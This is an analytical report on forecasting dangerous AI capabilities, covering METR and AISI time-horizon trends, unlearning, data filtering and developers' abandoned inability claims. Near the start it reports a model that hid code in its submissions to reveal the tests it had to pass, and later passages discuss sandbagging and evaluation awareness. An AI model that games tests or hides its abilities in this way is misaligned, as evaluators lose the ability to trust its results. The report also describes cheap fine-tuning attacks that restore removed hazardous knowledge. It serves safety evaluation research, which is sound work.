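In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found more cheating than in any public model it had run on the same scaffold. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the tests it had to pass. Its horizon depended on how METR scored such attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval | Time to a 40-hour threshold, doubling every 4 months |
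|---|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | about 7 months |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | already past |
| Counted as successes | over 270 hours | not given | already past |

METR considered none of these figures robust. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data on several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model, and 270 hours is far beyond what the tasks can measure. Counting every cheating attempt as a failure may underestimate the model's ability, because it might have been able to solve some of those tasks without cheating.

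METR instead relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend, and concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond other leading models and would not enable fully automated AI research. This is reasonable if Sol resembles its predecessors. But tests are partly meant to detect whether a model has departed from the trend, and the trend itself can't show that.

### AISI's estimates for hacking

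AISI applies the same method to hacking tasks, at 80% reliability and with a fixed budget of 2.5 million tokens. In November 2025 it estimated that the horizon doubled every 8 months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that its February 2026 estimate was 4.7 months. A developer that believed its model was three doublings from a threshold would have expected to cross it in 24 months under the November estimate and in about 14 months under the February one.

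Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends substantially. AISI could not tell whether they were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend. It had checked that the 4.7-month figure did not depend on any one earlier model, since leaving out each in turn gave 4.1 to 5.0 months. That check measures how well the line fits past models, and the next two models were still well above it. AISI stresses that its curve is not a prediction, and that the evidence does not show when AI will reach any particular threshold.

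A conclusion can also become outdated while the model's name stays the same. AISI later received a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, meaning a version saved later in its development. This checkpoint completed the industrial-control simulation that the earlier version had failed, in 3 of 10 attempts.

The latest result, from 1 December, is in AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). It describes a simulated company network with stronger security than AISI's earlier ones and no deliberately planted way in. The two Astra models took control of the network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median cost per run of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

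### When the doubling time itself changes

The formula assumes steady growth. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, starting at 4 months, two doublings take 7.6 months instead of 8, but ten take 26 months instead of 40. A wrong assumption about acceleration therefore causes a much larger error in a forecast of several years than in one of a few months.

Capability growth may accelerate because AI systems now help to build their successors. In November, METR published an 11-week investigation of this effect at Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that benchmark scores for the company's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. This is hard for outsiders to check because, as METR's *Independent Assessment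 of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Ramez Naam, a critic of such forecasts, cites a competing explanation from the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration.

Anthropic's policy sets a threshold for AI-driven acceleration, which is met when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reads METR's report as showing that Anthropic has already crossed this threshold. Anthropic has said only that it "may imminently meet" it. The confidence interval includes values above and below two, so the measurement can't settle whether the threshold has been crossed.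 This uncertainty about the present also limits how precisely anyone can forecast the date of a crossing.

*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post written after METR's January update, predicts a slowdown. It puts growth at about 10x a year, up from about 3x before 2024, and predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once RL takes up a sizable share of computing budgets and companies can no longer expand it so quickly. By December 2026 the slowdown had not appeared in AISI's hacking results. Some capabilities were also still growing exponentially in METR's latest tests of public models, published in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

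### Other ways to forecast

**Regression on public models.** Forecasters can fit a curve to the scores of many public models, relating general ability to performance on a particular kind of task, and use it to predict a new model's performance before anyone tests it. Researchers call such curves observational scaling laws because they come from existing models, not models trained for the experiment. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives a rule of thumb that about five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index correspond to a doubling of METR's 80% horizon. By this rule, a model ten points ahead of another should have about four times its horizon.

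This method takes few resources and helps testers check their elicitation. If a model scores far below its prediction only on dangerous tasks, it may be sandbagging, or its scaffold may be faulty. But the curve is based on the scores earlier testers got from earlier models, so it predicts a typical score, not the best obtainable one. The method can also fail for a model whose developer trained it unusually heavily on the dangerous skill or filtered that skill out of its training data.

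**Extrapolating an agent's performance to larger budgets.** Even when a model is fixed, the effort people put into eliciting its capabilities can grow. AISI found that each doubling of the token budget adds roughly the same amount to the success rate, so results at smaller budgets can be used to forecast results at larger ones. In its example, the model succeeded 30% of the time with 50 million tokens. If the trend continued, the same model would succeed about half the time with 800 million. That forecast needs testing before anyone relies on it, because performance may level off, but it is a better estimate of what a determined attacker could get than the score at 50 million.

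**Extrapolating rare behaviour.** Some dangers grow with the number of people who use a model. Jones and colleagues' method can forecast when these dangers will reach a given level, by tracking how the highest probability of a harmful answer rises with the number of prompts. Suppose the worst of 100 prompts produces a harmful answer once in 100,000 tries, and the worst of 1,000 prompts once in 10,000. If the pattern holds, the worst of 100,000 prompts will produce one once in 100 tries. If use grows tenfold a year, a model that now receives 1,000 such prompts will reach that level in two years. The researchers' forecasts were usually within a factor of ten of the true risk. That error is tolerable when the forecast is far below the acceptable risk, but not when it is close.

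**Expert panels.** Organisers ask each panel member a precise question, such as whether a model will pass a named test by a given date, and combine the answers, often by taking the median. Panels can cover dangers that have no benchmark. Organisers can score each forecast by the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A 20% forecast for an event that happens scores 0.64, while a 50% forecast always scores 0.25.

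### How expert expectations have turned out

Recent expectations have been wrong in both directions. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI's Zero Energy network took five months to design, build and secure, and that models solved it the first time AISI used it. Metro Libre's *Dos modelos de OpenAI superan exigente prueba de seguridad informática* reports that Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, said nobody had expected a model to pass until the following year.

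According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ryan Greenblatt, who led the work on password-locked models, had expected AI to speed up AI research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR estimated that the overall speed-up at Anthropic was about 1.9 times, most of it due to AI. The designers of the laboratory trial with novices erred in the opposite direction, expecting far more participants to complete the central tasks than actually did.

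*AI 2027*, a well-known forecast published by the AI Futures Project in 2025, described AI systems that would soon automate AI research. thezvi considers the research speed-up at Anthropic several months ahead of that timeline, while Naam calculates that the scenario overestimated the length of real tasks AI can complete by a factor of more than 100. Both can be right, since research may speed up a lot while people still do the parts that AI can't.

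Some forecasts have held. After testing GPT-5, METR concluded that further incremental development of similar models was unlikely to create serious risks from automated AI research or from models copying themselves. This conclusion applied only if the changes were incremental, and METR checked that condition by testing a successor, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It found a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, in line with the trend.

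These expectations came from individuals and small teams, mostly without probabilities, and surprising misses get more attention than forecasts that come true. They are good evidence that expert opinion can be wrong by a year or by a factor of several, but not of how often this happens.

### Whether benchmark trends carry over to real threats

Naam's main objection is that benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do in practice. Models succeed 80% of the time on real research tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and, after his adjustments, 16 minutes at OpenAI. The task lengths extrapolated from benchmarks are 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. If a 33-fold gap stayed constant, it would delay crossing a threshold by about five doublings, or 20 months at a 4-month doubling time. Naam argues that the gap is widening, which would make the delay longer.

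OpenAI's own figures support the existence of the gap but also show fast growth. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that from March to October 2026 its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents therefore did better on the longer tasks in October than on tasks half as long in March. Unless the mix of work changed, the horizon at 23% reliability more than doubled in seven months. According to Naam, progress at 80% reliability was much slower, but an attacker who can easily retry may not need that level of reliability.

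The trend probably carries over to some threats more than others. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, found that acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning works well because software can check the answers. METR's November tests included work that requires judgement, such as designing new evaluations, and its staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Breaking into a computer is like programming in that the attacker can quickly see whether it worked. A months-long weapons project has no such quick check, so a forecast based on programming tasks may give too early a date for it.

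Even in hacking, the tests are easier than some real targets. Zero Energy had no human defenders, AISI had switched off one of Windows' security features, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. But AISI called the result a lower bound, because better scaffolds, larger budgets or human help could improve it.

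### Scales, jumps and saturated tests

The formula also assumes that doubling is the right way to describe growth. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no measure of AI capability has equal steps like those of the Celsius scale, so the shape of a trend may come from the measure. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found an example in METR's data. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Models passed through this easier range in 2023 and 2024, so trends that include those years may overstate how fast growth will be on longer tasks.

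The choice of curve can matter more than the doubling time. If a time horizon has just grown from 6 to 12 hours in four months, doubling takes it to 40 hours in about 7 months, while adding 6 hours every four months takes almost 19. METR defends the exponential curve on the grounds that it fitted the data from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line did. To set an expiry date, a developer needs only a measure that follows a predictable path up to a fixed threshold, even if equal steps on that measure aren't equal steps of "true" capability. The developer still has to show that the threshold corresponds to the danger.

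Sudden jumps in capability are harder to plan for. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt on Zero Energy, and GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI launched about ten weeks after METR's report on Sol, solved it in every completed run. A forecaster who followed only the pass rate would have seen zero and then 100%. AISI also counts how many steps of an attack a model completes, and such partial scores can give earlier warning. A developer can widen its margin by the largest jump on record and test every new checkpoint, but neither precaution protects against a larger jump.

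By the time a model approaches a threshold, the test may no longer measure its ability accurately. METR calls its time horizon estimates above 16 hours unreliable. AISI's longest hacking task takes an expert 12 hours, and Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at all six tasks of eight hours or more. Without the cap on tokens, success rates were so high that AISI could not calculate a time horizon at all. The hypothetical 40-hour threshold is beyond the range of both sets of tasks, so any forecast of when a model will cross it is partly guesswork.

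Longer tasks would help, and METR added some in November. But Zero Energy took five months to prepare, which is longer than the recent doubling time for hacking tasks. Developers that want to rely on forecasts need to start building the next test well before models master the current one.

### A guarantee or a bound

No set of tests can guarantee that a model will never cross the threshold, whatever elicitation methods people invent. A probabilistic bound is a weaker claim, such as "there is at most a 5% chance that anyone with a million dollars could bring this model past the threshold before June." Anyone who sets such a bound has to specify the attacker's resources, the period and the acceptable chance of being wrong.

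To bound the date when a model will cross a threshold, a developer has to use the upper end of the capability estimate. In METR's January table, the upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 is 2.3 times the central estimate. If the same ratio applied to a model with a measured time horizon of 12 hours, the developer would have to plan for about 28 hours. With a 4-month doubling time, the horizon would reach 40 hours in about two months, compared with seven months from the central estimate. The developer also has to subtract the time needed to retest the model and add safeguards. METR needs at least one to two weeks for a time-horizon evaluation. The interval covers only chance variation in tasks and runs, so allowing for the elicitation gap would shorten the period further.

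A bound is useful because people can check it against events. If a developer's 95% bounds are sound, about one in twenty should fail. Building a long enough record to test this takes a long time, because a developer whose bounds hold only 80% of the time would still have about an 11% chance of seeing no failures in ten bounds.

An expiry date is useful only if the developer can act on it. Once the weights are public it can't, so the bound has to hold for as long as people keep copies. Open-weight releases also limit how long a dangerous capability stays with a few companies. AISI found that a recent open-weight model was 4 to 7 months behind the leading models in hacking, compared with 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

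## Removing a capability instead of testing for it

A developer can also try to make a model unable to do something, then use elicitation to check whether it worked. A low score is more reassuring if the reviewer already had reason to think the model incapable, such as evidence that it never saw the material it would need. Because a model can't hide a capability it never learned, this evidence also holds up against sandbagging.

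Researchers have tried erasing a capability after training, hardening a model so that attackers can't easily restore the capability, and keeping the relevant material out of the training data. The usual test is to fine-tune the altered model and measure how much training it takes to bring the capability back. Most experiments use a harmless subject, such as medicine, as a stand-in for the dangerous one.

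### Unlearning

In unlearning, the developer takes a finished model and trains it to do badly on text about the unwanted subject while keeping its other abilities. A common method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), pushes the model's internal response to that text in a random direction. Unlearning is meant to give a stronger guarantee than training the model to refuse, because a clever prompt can't extract knowledge the model no longer has.

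This guarantee usually fails under fine-tuning. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024) tested several common unlearning methods, including RMU, on information that models had learned in pretraining, the main stage of training on huge amounts of text. Whenever unlearning had left a model's other abilities intact, fine-tuning recovered at least 88% of the model's original accuracy on that information.

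A large recovery in a model's score after an attack doesn't prove that the knowledge was still there, since the attack might have taught it again. Training on unrelated text is a better check. *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (2024) reports that when unlearned models were fine-tuned on ordinary web text, their scores on the biology they had supposedly lost returned to about the original level, in most cases within 100 steps. So little general text can hardly have taught the models the answers.

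Unlearning seems to change how a model retrieves knowledge without truly altering the knowledge itself. *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) found this for the methods it studied. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) found that even unrelated fine-tuning mostly reversed the change that erasure had made to the weights, which would explain why so little training is enough to recover the knowledge.

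A developer that tests an unlearned model only by asking it questions could therefore conclude that the knowledge is gone when it is only hidden, as it is in a password-locked model.

### Training for tamper resistance

Tamper-resistance training is meant to make the removal of a capability last. During training, the developer simulates an attack by fine-tuning the model on the unwanted material, and adjusts the weights so that this fine-tuning achieves little. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) tested one such method, TAR, against 26 fine-tuning attacks in biology and 24 each in chemistry and computer security, most of them 500 steps long. TAR did better than earlier safeguards, which most of the attacks defeated. But its protection varied when an attack updated only a small part of the weights or used learning rates unlike those in the simulated attacks.

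O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) left TAR out of their comparisons in *Deep Ignorance* because it was compute-intensive and delicate, and because earlier tests had found that it struggled to resist fine-tuning and made the model less fluent. According to *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026), current safeguards improve a model's safety but don't remove the harmful knowledge it acquired in pretraining.

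A claim such as "this model resists 500 steps of fine-tuning" is also hard to interpret. *TamperBench* (2026), which ran nine attacks on 21 open-weight models, reports that studies differ in the attacks they use, the attackers they assume and the metrics they choose. The number of steps is also not much of an obstacle by itself. O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone able to run 100 steps almost certainly has the computers, code and skill to run thousands.

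### Filtering the training data

Filtering removes documents about the unwanted subject before pretraining, so that the model never learns it. An attacker then has to teach the subject to the model, which should take more data and computing power than reviving something it already knows.

The fullest public test is *Deep Ignorance*, by researchers at AISI, the University of Oxford and the non-profit research group EleutherAI. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. A keyword search first flagged any document containing at least two of about 6,000 listed terms. The strong filter removed every flagged document, which was 8.4% of documents in the main stage of training and 9.4% in a short final stage. In the final stage, the weak filter used a small classifier to review the flagged documents, which reduced the share removed to 5%. Filtering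 increased the total computation by less than 1%.

The researchers tested the filtered models with multiple-choice questions on biology that is related to biological threats but not itself dangerous. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original questions, so they used harder subsets. The filtered models scored close to chance, and their general abilities barely changed.

O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of scientific papers, the same collection the questions came from. The filtered models improved, but EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post about the study, reports that they were still noticeably worse than the unfiltered model. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text didn't raise the filtered models' scores, whereas it quickly undid circuit-breaking, which the researchers had applied to other models for comparison. The filtered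 models therefore behaved as though they lacked the knowledge.

EleutherAI calls this "tamper-resistance" because it doesn't expect filtering to withstand unlimited good data. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that a single run of the attack would cost about $50 and that reversing the safeguard would cost less than $100. The second estimate may be too low, because the run did not fully close the gap, but most attackers could afford even a run several times longer. Good data may cost far more. O'Brien and colleagues note that the collection they used cost over $200,000 to make, including its test questions.

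### Developers' own results

Anthropic researchers found a smaller effect in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025). They used a classifier to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data, then pretrained matching models on the filtered and unfiltered data. Filtering lowered accuracy on multiple-choice questions about hazardous subjects from 33.7% to 30.8%. Random guessing would score 25%, so the filter removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing. Scores on general knowledge, code and prose did not drop significantly. But the unfiltered model was less than nine points above chance, so the experiment is weak evidence of how filtering would affect a model that knows the subject well.

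The researchers also found that a classifier's test score didn't predict how well it worked as a filter. The method that best recognised harmful documents in a synthetic test didn't help as a second check on real training data, and harmful knowledge rose slightly when they added it. They left resistance to fine-tuning for future work.

Other developers disclose less. OpenAI said it filtered harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, from the data for gpt-oss (Fortune, 2025). *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filtering personal data and sexual content, and leaves detection tailored to individual harms for later. O'Brien and colleagues observe that no company has said precisely what it removed, how much, or how it measured the effect. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI told Fortune that companies are "incredibly secretive" about pretraining because of competition and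 copyright concerns. Outside reviewers can't yet give a developer's filtering much weight, because the evidence for it is in training data they can't inspect.

### Making filtering harder to undo

Filtering out whole documents misses dangerous passages in otherwise harmless documents. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens instead, using medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. With token filtering, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. With document filtering, it did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one-thirtieth. To match the unfiltered model, the token-filtered model needed training on 13 times as much medical text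 as a model treated with the unlearning method RMU.

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that lets the model learn a subject but confines that knowledge to a small part of the network. Documents labelled as biology could update only that part, which the researchers deleted after training. Biology documents that were missed in labelling also mostly updated the same part, so the method tolerates labelling mistakes that would make a filter ineffective. In a model trained on Wikipedia, biology took 350 fine-tuning steps to recover, the same as after strict filtering, compared with 50 after RMU. The method slowed training by about 6%.

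In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical documents out of the training data, but after every 50 ordinary training steps they took one step that trained the model to predict some of those documents worse. At about a billion weights, the resulting model needed 20 times as much medical text to catch up with a model trained on unfiltered data as a model trained on the filtered data alone.

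Maiwald and colleagues tested filtering on protein models, which developers usually release with open weights. They removed viral proteins from the training data of models with 8 million to 3 billion weights. Performance on viral proteins fell, most of all in the largest models, while performance on other proteins stayed almost the same. Fine-tuning on the removed sequences then restored performance on viral proteins, for less than $80 of computing even at the largest size.

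| Study | Subject removed | Largest model | Training needed to match the unfiltered model |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | Biology related to threats | 6.9 billion weights | Still behind after 305 million tokens |
| Shilov and colleagues | Biology | 254 million weights | 92 million tokens after strict filtering, 13 million after RMU |
| Glarou and Jaggi | Medicine | 1 billion weights | 0.1 million tokens after filtering, 2.1 million with suppression added |
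| Maiwald and colleagues | Viral proteins | 3 billion weights | Under 1.4 billion tokens of protein sequence |

The token counts can't be compared between studies, since each used its own subject, attack and definition of recovery. Only the ratios within a study mean much, and even with a large ratio, the attacker may need few tokens. Glarou and Jaggi's 20-fold improvement raised the number the attacker needed from 0.1 million to 2.1 million, or 0.01% of the tokens they used for pretraining.

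Nobody knows whether these defences would be stronger or weaker in a frontier model. Filtering hurt larger models more in both Rathi and Radford's experiments and those of Maiwald and colleagues. But Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed a smaller share of their pretraining tokens to recover, while Maiwald and colleagues found that they needed a larger share.

### What removal cannot reach

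A model can use facts it never learned if someone puts them in the prompt or gives it a search tool. When O'Brien and colleagues included a paper's abstract with each question, the filtered models did nearly as well as the unfiltered one. Adding circuit-breaking prevented this, but combining the abstracts with fine-tuning defeated every defence they tried. They argue that an attacker with a search tool could read the same pages without the model, so the extra help would be limited. That is plausible for simple facts, but less so when a capable model can find, connect and explain difficult papers for a novice.

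O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not for broad tendencies. Models that other researchers had trained without toxic text were not consistently harder to corrupt by fine-tuning. Hacking poses a related problem because it draws on programming and an understanding of computer systems, which appear throughout the training data and which customers pay for. None of these filtering experiments tested hacking. Even in biology, training on related material can restore some of what a filter removes. When Maiwald and colleagues trained a filtered model to predict the effects of mutations in non-viral proteins only, it closed 63% of its original gap on viral proteins.

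Removing a dangerous capability can also remove useful ones, because the facts that could help an attacker also help people who develop vaccines. Chen and colleagues found that an overly aggressive filter mostly harmed ordinary chemistry and biology ability. Rathi and Radford's filtered models scored around chance on medical exams, as intended, but also lost a little ability in biology. A developer can reduce this loss by keeping two versions of the model. Shilov and colleagues' method produces both from one training run, keeping the set-aside part for trusted users and deleting it for everyone else.

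### The inability claims each method can support

For a model on a developer's servers, unlearning can support the claim that customers won't get the capability out by prompting, if testers have tried hard to do so and failed. The claim fails if the developer lets customers fine-tune the model, since harmless training data may be enough to bring the knowledge back. It also fails if someone steals the weights. Tamper-resistance training is meant for those two cases, but so far it supports only a claim about the attacks the developer tried.

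Filtering supports the stronger claim that the model doesn't contain the knowledge, so getting past its refusals yields little. The developer also has to control what the model can search for and read, and that part of the case is a control argument. EleutherAI suggests using this control to connect the model to a restricted database only when it is working for trusted users.

For a model with public weights, unlearning supports almost no inability claim. Filtering supports the claim that attackers without both good data and some skill at fine-tuning won't get the capability from this model. The strict inability argument has to hold even if anyone can fine-tune the model, so it fails when restoring the capability costs less than $100 in computing. Even the more limited claim won't hold for novices for long, because one skilled person can restore the capability and publish the result for everyone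 else.

A developer that filters its data is in an unusually good position to test how far the claim holds, because it already has the documents it removed. It can fine-tune the model on them, as Maiwald and colleagues did, and measure how dangerous the model becomes. If the model still stays well below the threshold, the developer has much better evidence of inability than the filter alone provides.

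## Inability claims developers have made and given up

In early 2025, the leading AI companies still justified releasing their models mainly by what the models could not do. In Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, Lawrence Chan of METR described the companies as implicitly relying on low benchmark scores, and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research predicted that "inability arguments will fail over the next year." The tests were already getting too easy. In September 2024, two months after the release of LAB-Bench, a set of biology research tasks, OpenAI's o1-preview scored 75% at fixing errors in laboratory instructions, against about 79% for human experts with internet access.

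The companies have since given up several of these claims, and their system cards and risk reports record when and why.

### Biology and chemistry

Anthropic used to claim that its models could not significantly help people with a basic scientific or technical education to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It still made that claim for Claude Sonnet 3.7, but warned that its models might soon need stricter protections.

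Anthropic gave up the claim with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Its *System card* (2025) for that model describes tests including trials of how much the model helped people plan to acquire a bioweapon, red-teaming by experts, long virology tasks, and attempts to get around the screening of DNA orders. Anthropic reported that Opus 4 was clearly better than Sonnet 3.7 at some of the proxy tasks. The company could no longer rule out the danger, so it launched the model under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), its stricter protections against misuse and theft of the weights. In TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, said the company was "not claiming affirmatively we know for sure this model is risky."

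Anthropic gave up the claim because scores had risen until it no longer trusted the remaining gap, not because of any single result. It also wanted the protections working before it needed them. The company ruled out the need for the next level of protections, so the same round of testing ended an inability claim about known weapons and supported another at a higher threshold.

OpenAI followed in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a model from the same family as o3 that could use a web browser and a command line. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its High threshold in biology, though o3 already beat the experts on all but one of the company's own tests. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent system card* reports that the company treated the new model as High despite having no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* records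 that SecureBio also tested the model externally. OpenAI soon applied the same precaution to the reasoning version of GPT-5.

Biosecurity specialists welcomed the decision. NTI's *Risky Business* praised OpenAI for acting without definitive evidence of risk. A forum post, *ChatGPT Agent*, criticized OpenAI for not saying whether it had put in place the security controls that its own framework requires for a High rating.

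Other companies had similar models and came to different conclusions. In *Ryan Greenblatt's Shortform*, Greenblatt thought that o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro were about as likely as Opus 4 to cross Anthropic's threshold and had much worse protections. If he was right, whether an inability claim was kept or given up in mid-2025 depended as much on the company as on the model. The later laboratory trial with novices used models of that generation, but it was too small to rule out a moderate benefit and so could not settle the matter.

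By 2026 Anthropic had divided the danger into two levels. A CB-1 model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, while a CB-2 model could substitute for the rare experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. In July, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 stated that the model has CB-1 capabilities. Sixteen months earlier, the company had only been unable to rule out this kind of help. It judged that the same model fell short of CB-2, "with some uncertainty."

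Some of the evidence for that surviving claim comes from exercises in which experts work with the model. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by thezvi, quotes the results for Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November. One scenario concerned bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, and another rare earths. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished the task within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Claude Opus 5.5. But no report has ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often cited papers of little relevance or overestimated how new an idea was.

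The teams also reported significant trouble with the software and tools around the model. METR would call many such failures spurious, since a better setup might remove them, so the exercise probably underestimates what a well-equipped team could do. thezvi agrees that Mythos 5.2 is unlikely to have crossed CB-2, but asks what score would have persuaded Anthropic that it had. Without an answer, Anthropic can keep judging each modest improvement to be below the threshold.

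OpenAI's position is similar. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, rates both GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol High in biology and chemistry, below Critical, the top level. Turner's *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) describes some of the newer tests. In one, the model predicts the outcomes of 21 experiments that seven academics have run but not yet made public, so it can't have learned the answers in training. In another, it tries to carry out a simulated laboratory workflow by itself, modifying the DNA of three harmless organisms.

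*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, reports that scores fell slightly on the tests for High and rose slightly on the tests for Critical. OpenAI also reported more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, and thezvi worries that the model may be sandbagging, so the small fall in scores is not very reassuring.

### Hacking

In February 2026, OpenAI treated a model as High in cybersecurity for the first time, again as a precaution, with its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. In August it announced that it could not rule out that the unreleased GPT-6 Astra had reached the next threshold, Critical. On 1 September it announced that Astra had reached that level, and it published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) two days later.

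The "cannot rule out" stage at the Critical threshold lasted less than a month, whereas in biology Anthropic took more than a year to go from doubt to a positive finding at the lower level. One likely reason is that testers can check hacking directly, by seeing whether a model finds a flaw in real software.

In November, OpenAI gave a few vetted customers access to GPT-6 Cyber, a model it had designed for offensive security work. The Indian Express's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with ‘Critical’ cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI's researchers used it to find 81 previously unknown flaws in Mozilla's Firefox browser that Mozilla classed as high severity. The model also helped to write working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, and 588 of those flaws were previously unknown. These are OpenAI's own figures, but Mozilla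 has begun to release fixes. Evidence like this is enough to reject a claim of inability without arguing that the tests behind the claim were imperfect.

OpenAI has also stopped testing whether its models reach the High threshold for hacking, which is lower than Critical. The GPT-6.2 card groups tests by the threshold they help to assess. Biology has groups for both High and Critical, but hacking has only a group for Critical.

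Anthropic still makes an inability claim about cyber operations. According to thezvi, the company holds that Mythos 5.2 remains below its second cyber tier, which requires a model to run cyber operations "completely and autonomously," develop new offensive capabilities, and adapt to keep its access. A model could do most of the work of an attack and still not meet that definition. The tests are also becoming weaker evidence for the claim. Mythos 5.2 essentially saturated one exploit-writing benchmark, ExploitBench, and solved 341 of the 869 tasks in another, ExploitGym, which includes some impossible tasks.

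For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic had partly relied on training choices. In *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi attributes some of the model's weakness in offensive hacking and biology to the company avoiding relevant training. As with data filtering, this gives a reviewer a reason to expect a low score before any test, but the weakness may not last as general ability grows.

Google's position also seems to be weakening. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, thezvi reports that in October Google could not rule out that its new leading model had reached several of the company's thresholds.

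### AI research

The main threshold for AI research concerns how fast a company's models improve, which no test of a single model can measure. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that this threshold can be met in two ways under Anthropic's policy. The first is a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is progress at twice the baseline rate, plausibly caused by AI, in a trend that looks likely to accelerate further.

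Anthropic had been moving towards this threshold for some time. Thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.5* reports that when Anthropic released that model in November 2025, it expected to treat later models as if they needed the next level of protection for autonomy. In February 2026 Anthropic published a separate report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, linked from that model's *System Card* (2026). But it still claimed to be below the acceleration threshold, and its Opus 5.5 card in September reported no sustained twofold acceleration.

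Several estimates of the speed-up followed one another in 2026:

| Source of the estimate | Pace of progress relative to the baseline |
|---|---|
| Private version of Anthropic's August Risk Report, as METR calculated it | 1.97x |
| Opus 5.5 system card | at least 1.5x |
| Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7x |
| METR's assessment, 5 November | 1.9x (1.5x to 2.8x) |
| Mythos 5.2 system card, 9 November | 1.88x (1.62x to 2.28x) |

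In the public version of the August report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. The figure was 1.97, so this was true, but METR thought it understated the acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that the company had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

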